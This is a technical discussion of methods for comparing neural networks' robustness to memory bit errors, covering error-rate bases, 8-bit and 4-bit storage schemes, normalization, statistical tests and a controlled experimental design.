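Two networks under comparison usually differ in size, and at the same bit error rate (BER) the larger one receives more bit flips. Before calling either network more robust, an engineer has to decide whether to count those extra flips against the larger one.

### Equal error rates, equal flips or equal hardware

Comparing two networks at the same BER gives every exposed bit in both the same chance of flipping. The comparison shows which network keeps more accuracy in the same kind of memory at the same voltage, or after the same time under radiation. A larger network has more exposed bits, so it gets more flips on average, as it would on a real device.

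An engineer can compare two networks by injecting the same number of flips into each, on average. If the networks have B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> exposed bits and the engineer tests the first at a bit error rate of p<sub>1</sub>, the second needs a rate of p<sub>1</sub>B<sub>1</sub>/B<sub>2</sub>. This comparison suits research into why a design is robust, because it separates the harm done by each flip from the number of flips.

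Comparing networks under equal hardware conditions means fixing a physical quantity, such as the energy budget or the time between reloads, and testing each network at its resulting error rate. This is the right basis for deciding which network to deploy.

The three bases of comparison can lead to different conclusions. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* gives results for 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one CIFAR-10 architecture, with the same limit on weight magnitude. In the last row of the table, memory energy is capped at 70% of what the 8-bit network uses at full voltage. This cap is based on the assumptions that energy is proportional to the number of bits read and that running at a BER of 1% saves 30% of the energy per access.

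| Held equal | Error, 8-bit network | Error, 4-bit network |
|---|---|---|
| BER of 0.5% | 6.95% | 7.71% |
| About 220,000 flips | 6.95% (BER 0.5%) | 10.62% (BER 1%) |
| Memory energy of at most 70% | 8.93% (BER 1%) | 5.29% (no bit errors) |

The 8-bit network is slightly better at an equal BER and much better at an equal number of flips. Under the energy cap, the 4-bit network is better because it reads half as many bits and can stay at full voltage.

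### Does a wider network break more easily?

The choice of basis matters for the width experiment by Bacellar and colleagues, described earlier. At a BER of 10<sup>−5</sup>, their FP32 digit network lost nearly 40 points of accuracy with 1,024 hidden units and little with 64, but the wider version also received 16 times as many flips. If every flip had the same chance of ruining the network, whatever its width, and a ruined network fell from 98% accuracy to 10%, a 40-point loss from 261 flips would imply a chance of about 0.23% per flip. The table applies that figure to the other widths to show how much of the difference the number of flips could explain.

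| Hidden units | Exposed bits | Expected flips | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6 million | 16 | 3 points |
| 256 | 6.5 million | 65 | 12 points |
| 1,024 | 26.1 million | 261 | 40 points (fitted) |

A three-point loss is consistent with a network that "remains robust", so the number of flips is enough to explain the published contrast. Width could still have other effects. Bacellar and colleagues describe the 64-unit result only in words, and if flips were half or twice as harmful in that network, its loss would be about 2 or 6 points, which would also fit their description.

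Their explanation, that errors build up across more inputs, assumes that weight errors tend to have the same sign. The sum of such errors grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, and the squared error grows with n<sup>2</sup>. The algebra is correct, but the explanation fits the experiment poorly. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit has 784 inputs at every width. Only the ten output units gain inputs as the network widens, and their weights make up 1.3% of the total.

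The systematic error is also very small at this BER. In FP32, flips of bit 30 cause most of the squared error. If such a flip changes weight i by δ<sub>i</sub>, the random part of the squared error is about pΣx<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>δ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> and the systematic part is p<sup>2</sup>(Σx<sub>i</sub>δ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the systematic part is at most pn times the random part. For n = 1,024 inputs and a BER of p = 10<sup>−5</sup>, that is about 1%.

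A direct test would be to run the 64-unit network at a BER of 1.6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, where it also receives about 261 flips. If it lost about 40 points, the number of flips would explain the whole difference. A smaller loss would mean that width makes each flip more harmful, and a larger loss would mean that the extra units provide redundancy.

The depth experiment has the same problem. Bacellar and colleagues compared networks with one to six layers and found that deeper ones were less robust. They attribute this to each layer amplifying the errors of the one before. If these are hidden layers of 256 units, the six-layer network has about 2.6 times as many bits as the one-layer network. In their model, the squared error grows in proportion to depth even without amplification, because each layer adds errors of its own. Only a steeper decline than this growth would produce is evidence of amplification.

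Two other experiments in the same study are better controlled. The first varied the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, without changing the number of weights. Networks with ReLU, which passes positive values through without limit, failed first. Those with a step function, which outputs one of two values, lasted longest, because even a huge error can only switch a unit from one value to the other. The second experiment compared sparse and dense networks of equal stored size, including the overhead of recording which weights are present. Networks with at least 90% of their connections removed outperformed dense ones, so their advantage cannot come from having fewer bit flips.

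### Five ways to store 8-bit weights

Number formats can differ even when they are all 8-bit. Stutz and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with five 8-bit schemes. The table gives the average error for each scheme over 50 fault patterns, and each scheme after the first adds one change to the one above it.

| Scheme | Clean error | BER 0.05% | BER 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
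| A separate range for each layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range no longer centred on zero | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer instead of truncating | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

The clean errors differ by only 0.31 points, but at a BER of 0.5% the errors range from 11% to 91%. This range is far larger than the difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit networks above. A study that compared two architectures stored in different schemes could therefore mistake an effect of the storage format for an effect of the architecture.

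The largest gap arises because, with one range for the whole network, the largest weight anywhere sets the step size. Flipping the top bit then changes any weight by half of that range, even in a layer whose weights are tiny. A separate range for each layer keeps the change closer to that layer's normal values.

The ranking also depends on the bit error rate (BER). The second scheme has a lower error than the fourth at a BER of 0.05% but a higher error at 0.5%, which a comparison at a single BER would not have shown.

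The effect of changing from signed to unsigned integers is harder to explain. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the sign bit of a signed integer loses its meaning when the range is not centred on zero. But if bits flip independently, the two encodings should behave almost identically, because flipping bit k moves the weight by 2<sup>k</sup> steps in either one (128 steps for the top bit). The measured gap is also too large to come from the choice of fault patterns. Each row is a separately trained network, so differences in training or in how the program converts numbers to integers are more likely causes. Training several networks with each scheme would show which rows differ reliably.

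Rounding matters even more at 4 bits. With truncation, the 4-bit network had a clean error of 5.81% but was already at chance accuracy at a BER of 0.01%. With rounding to the nearest integer, its error was 5.29% when clean and 7.71% at a BER of 0.5%, as shown in the earlier table.

Formats also differ in what they store besides the weights. The integer networks in Bacellar and colleagues' comparison use affine quantization, in which the weights in each layer share a scale and an offset called the zero-point. In the first layer of the 256-unit digit network, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit zero-point would be 0.0025% of the stored bits. But a flip in either one affects every weight in the layer, and at a BER of 10<sup>−3</sup> the scale has a 3% chance of containing a flipped bit. A comparison should expose such values to bit flips in every format or in none.

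### Normalization and training

Normalization layers can change the result as much as the storage scheme. Stutz and colleagues compared batch normalization with group normalization, with and without weight clipping. Group normalization computes its averages from the current image instead of using stored ones.

| Normalization | Weights | Clean error | BER 0.1% | BER 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Unclipped | 4.32% | 5.54% | 11.28% |
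| Batch | Unclipped | 3.83% | 6.36% | 52.52% |
| Group | Clipped | 4.82% | 5.58% | 6.95% |
| Batch | Clipped | 4.46% | 5.32% | 8.25% |

At a BER of 0.5%, batch normalization adds 41 points of error without clipping but only 1.3 points with it. At a BER of 0.1% with clipping, the network with batch normalization is more accurate than the one without. Whether to avoid batch normalization therefore depends on how the network was trained and the bit error rate it will run at.

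The type of normalization matters when comparing architectures. Convolutional networks often use batch normalization, while vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes its averages from the current input. Giving every network the same type of normalization removes that difference but may change their clean errors by different amounts. Switching from batch to group normalization raised ResNet-50's clean error from 3.91% to 5.88%, but raised it only from 4.04% to 4.34% for the simpler network that Stutz and colleagues used in most of their tests.

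Training choices can affect robustness while barely changing clean accuracy. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network towards 90% confidence in the correct class instead of 100%. With weights clipped at 0.15, it raised the clean error only from 4.42% to 4.67%, but it raised the error at a BER of 1% from 13.08% to 29.40%. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network with small weights can reach high confidence only by spreading its decision over many of them, and that this redundancy protects it. Label smoothing lowers the target confidence, so the network has less need to spread its decision. With weights clipped more tightly, at 0.05, label smoothing made almost no difference (7.18% and 7.30%).

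Because retraining also changes the result, each version needs several training runs with different seeds. The engineer should average the results over the fault patterns within each trained network, then compare those averages between versions. If s is the standard deviation between trained networks, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions has a half-width of about 2.3s with three networks per version, 1.5s with five and 0.9s with ten.

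### Datasets and class counts

Results on different datasets often come from different networks. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, the digit network has 1.1 million weights, the CIFAR-10 network 5.5 million and the CIFAR-100 network 20.5 million. The CIFAR-100 network also has a different architecture, a Wide ResNet, because the simpler design had a clean error of 23.68% on that dataset, compared with 18.53% for the Wide ResNet. At the same BER, the CIFAR-100 network receives about 19 times as many flips as the digit network, so readers cannot tell from the curves how much of the difference between datasets comes from the images.

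The number of classes affects how far accuracy can fall before it reaches chance. A network with 95% clean accuracy can lose 85 points on ten classes and 94 points on 100 classes. Reporting the fraction of above-chance accuracy that a network retains corrects for this difference in scale, but not for differences in dataset difficulty, because faults change predictions more easily on hard images.

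CIFAR-100 can be used to study the effect of class count separately, because its 100 classes are also grouped into 20 broader ones. One network can be trained on the 100 labels and another on the 20, using the same images and changing only the size of the final layer. The 20-class task is still easier, so the two networks will have different accuracies without faults. Measuring the effect of faults only on images that both networks classify correctly without them removes part of that difference, but one network may still be more confident about those images.

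### ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small in SENTRY

Bhaduri and colleagues used their ViT-Small campaign to check whether the ViT-Tiny results were specific to that network. The failure rate was 2.93% for ViT-Tiny and 3.18% for ViT-Small. They concluded that the difference is not statistically significant because the 99% confidence intervals overlap.

That conclusion is correct, but overlap is a poor test because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is significant. For example, if ViT-Small's rate had been 3.45%, its 99% interval would still have overlapped ViT-Tiny's, although a difference that large would arise by chance only about 0.7% of the time.

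The direct test uses the difference between the two proportions. ViT-Tiny had 485 failures in 16,538 flips, and 3.18% of ViT-Small's 16,575 flips is about 527. The difference is 0.25 points, with a standard error of

√(0.0293 × 0.9707 / 16,538 + 0.0318 × 0.9682 / 16,575) ≈ 0.19 points.

ViT-Small's failure rate is higher than ViT-Tiny's by 1.3 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.19. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.62 points. In relative terms, ViT-Small's rate could be from 4% lower to 22% higher. The data rule out a large difference but don't show that the rates are equal. Detecting a true difference of 0.25 points with 80% probability would take about 76,000 flips in each network.

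Even a clear difference would not have shown an effect of architecture, because so much else changed.

| | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5.5 million | 21.7 million |
| Values per image patch | 192 | 384 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 6 |
| Dataset | EuroSAT (satellite images) | CIFAR-100 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 10 epochs, falling learning rate |
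| Clean accuracy, full test set | 97.9% | 90.99% |
| Images tested per flip | 1,000 | 128 |
| Limits for catastrophic and mission failure | 20% and 50% | 10% and 40% |

Some of these changes could cancel each other out. For instance, a harder dataset might raise the failure rate, while a smaller set of test images might hide minor failures.

The number format explains most of the similarity between the two networks' overall failure rates. Bit 30 is one of 32 bits and has almost the same failure rate in both networks, so it contributes about 2.7 percentage points to each overall rate. Any FP32 network whose weights are mostly below 2 in magnitude could have a similar rate, if it is equally sensitive to the enormous weights that flipping bit 30 produces.

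A difference does appear in the other exponent bits, 23 to 29. ViT-Tiny had 8 failures in 1,421 flips of these bits (0.56%). ViT-Small had about 36 in 2,457 (1.5%), a count inferred from the published share of failures due to bit 30. The p-value is about 0.01, and this gap would account for roughly 0.2 of the 0.25 percentage points between the overall failure rates. The difference still needs to be tested in a new campaign, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the results and the two campaigns used different failure limits.

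At the same BER, a trial on ViT-Small is more likely to contain a critical flip than a trial on ViT-Tiny, almost entirely because ViT-Small has 3.9 times as many bits. Under the earlier formula for critical flips, half of the trials contain at least one at a BER of 1.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for ViT-Tiny and 3.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> for ViT-Small, which is less than a quarter of the ViT-Tiny rate.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

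Recent evidence on whether transformers are more fragile than convolutional networks is mixed, and much of it comes from comparisons that change several things at once. Bhaduri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liao and Wang as suggesting that vision transformers generally degrade faster at the same bit error rate. Such a result can help in choosing between particular networks, but it would be evidence that attention causes the difference only if the networks also had similar numbers of bits, number formats and training.

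*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) has the best-matched images, since it tested two transformers and three convolutional networks on the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Engineers at AMD flipped one bit position at a time across many intermediate values and counted how many of the lowest bits they could disturb this way before accuracy fell by more than one point. BF16 is a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as FP32 but only seven mantissa bits.

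| Network | Type | Parameters | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 million | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 88 million | 14 | 8 | 27 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 25 million | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Convolutional | 5.3 million | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Convolutional | 5.4 million | 10 | 7 | 23 |

ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50 have identical results in all three formats, and the format matters much more than the type of network. This is good evidence that attention does not change which bits are important. One limitation is that the engineers injected faults mainly into attention scores in the transformers and into the outputs of convolutional blocks in the other networks, although they report that moving the injection site changed the tolerated number by at most one bit. A bigger limitation is that the test measures a threshold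 for bit positions, so two networks with the same threshold could still lose very different amounts of accuracy at a given BER.

Tonetto and colleagues' comparison of ten 8-bit ImageNet networks, described earlier, suggests the opposite. The transformer DeiT-T had about ten times ResNet-50's critical-fault rate with software injection, but only 2.7 times in circuit simulation, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the fault model. Comparing one pair of networks also cannot separate the effect of attention from the effects of size and training.

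Other studies include both types of network without comparing them. Bires and colleagues tested their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and their transformers on ImageNet, so the dataset changes whenever the architecture does. When they injected faults into weights, they covered all the layers of one network but only six or ten layers of the others. These differences do not matter for their purpose, which was to compare sampling methods within each network.

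Baradaran and colleagues tested tiny, small and base versions of the transformers ViT, DeiT and Swin on CIFAR-10. They found that larger models were more vulnerable, which they think is probably because errors spread through the network. But ViT-Base has about 16 times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny, so it also receives about 16 times as many flips at the same BER.

They also found Swin more fragile than the other two and suggest that its architecture may be responsible. The base versions provide the fairest test of that suggestion because they are close in size, with 88 million parameters for Swin and about 86 million for ViT. A standard Swin-Tiny, by contrast, has about 28 million parameters, five times as many as ViT-Tiny. ViT and DeiT have nearly identical architectures, so a difference between versions of the same size would point to training as the cause.

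### A design that changes one factor at a time

A controlled comparison starts from one reference network and changes a single factor in each variant. The reference here is a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with group normalization, clipped 8-bit weights and a separate range for each layer.

| Factor | Change from the reference | What to keep fixed or check |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Twice as many channels | Test at an equal BER and at an equal number of flips |
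| Number format | 4-bit weights | Same rounding, clipping and treatment of scales |
| Normalization | Batch instead of group | Use the stored averages, in inference mode |
| Training | Add label smoothing | Same number of epochs and same data augmentation |
| Dataset | SVHN, photographs of house numbers | Also ten classes and 32-by-32-pixel images |
| Class count | CIFAR-100 with 20 and with 100 labels | Compare these two networks with each other |
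| Architecture | A transformer with the same number of weight bits | Same training data, augmentation and number format |

The comparison in the last row is the hardest to make fairly, because a training recipe that suits a convolutional network may work badly for a transformer. One solution is to tune each network's training separately with the same amount of computation, then report the clean accuracy of both. The report should then describe the result as a comparison between two well-trained networks.

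This plan has nine versions, including the reference and both CIFAR-100 networks. Training each version five times gives 45 networks to test. Testing each network with 50 fault patterns at each of five error rates takes 11,250 trials, or about 31 hours at ten seconds per trial. The equal-flip test of width adds a few more hours. Versions with the same memory layout can share fault patterns, which allows paired comparisons.

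This kind of design cannot reveal interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, at a BER of 0.5%, batch normalization would look disastrous if the reference network had unclipped weights, but looks like a minor drawback with clipped weights. Testing all four combinations of two factors takes only one more version than testing each factor separately, so it is worth doing for the pair that matters most to the designer's decision.
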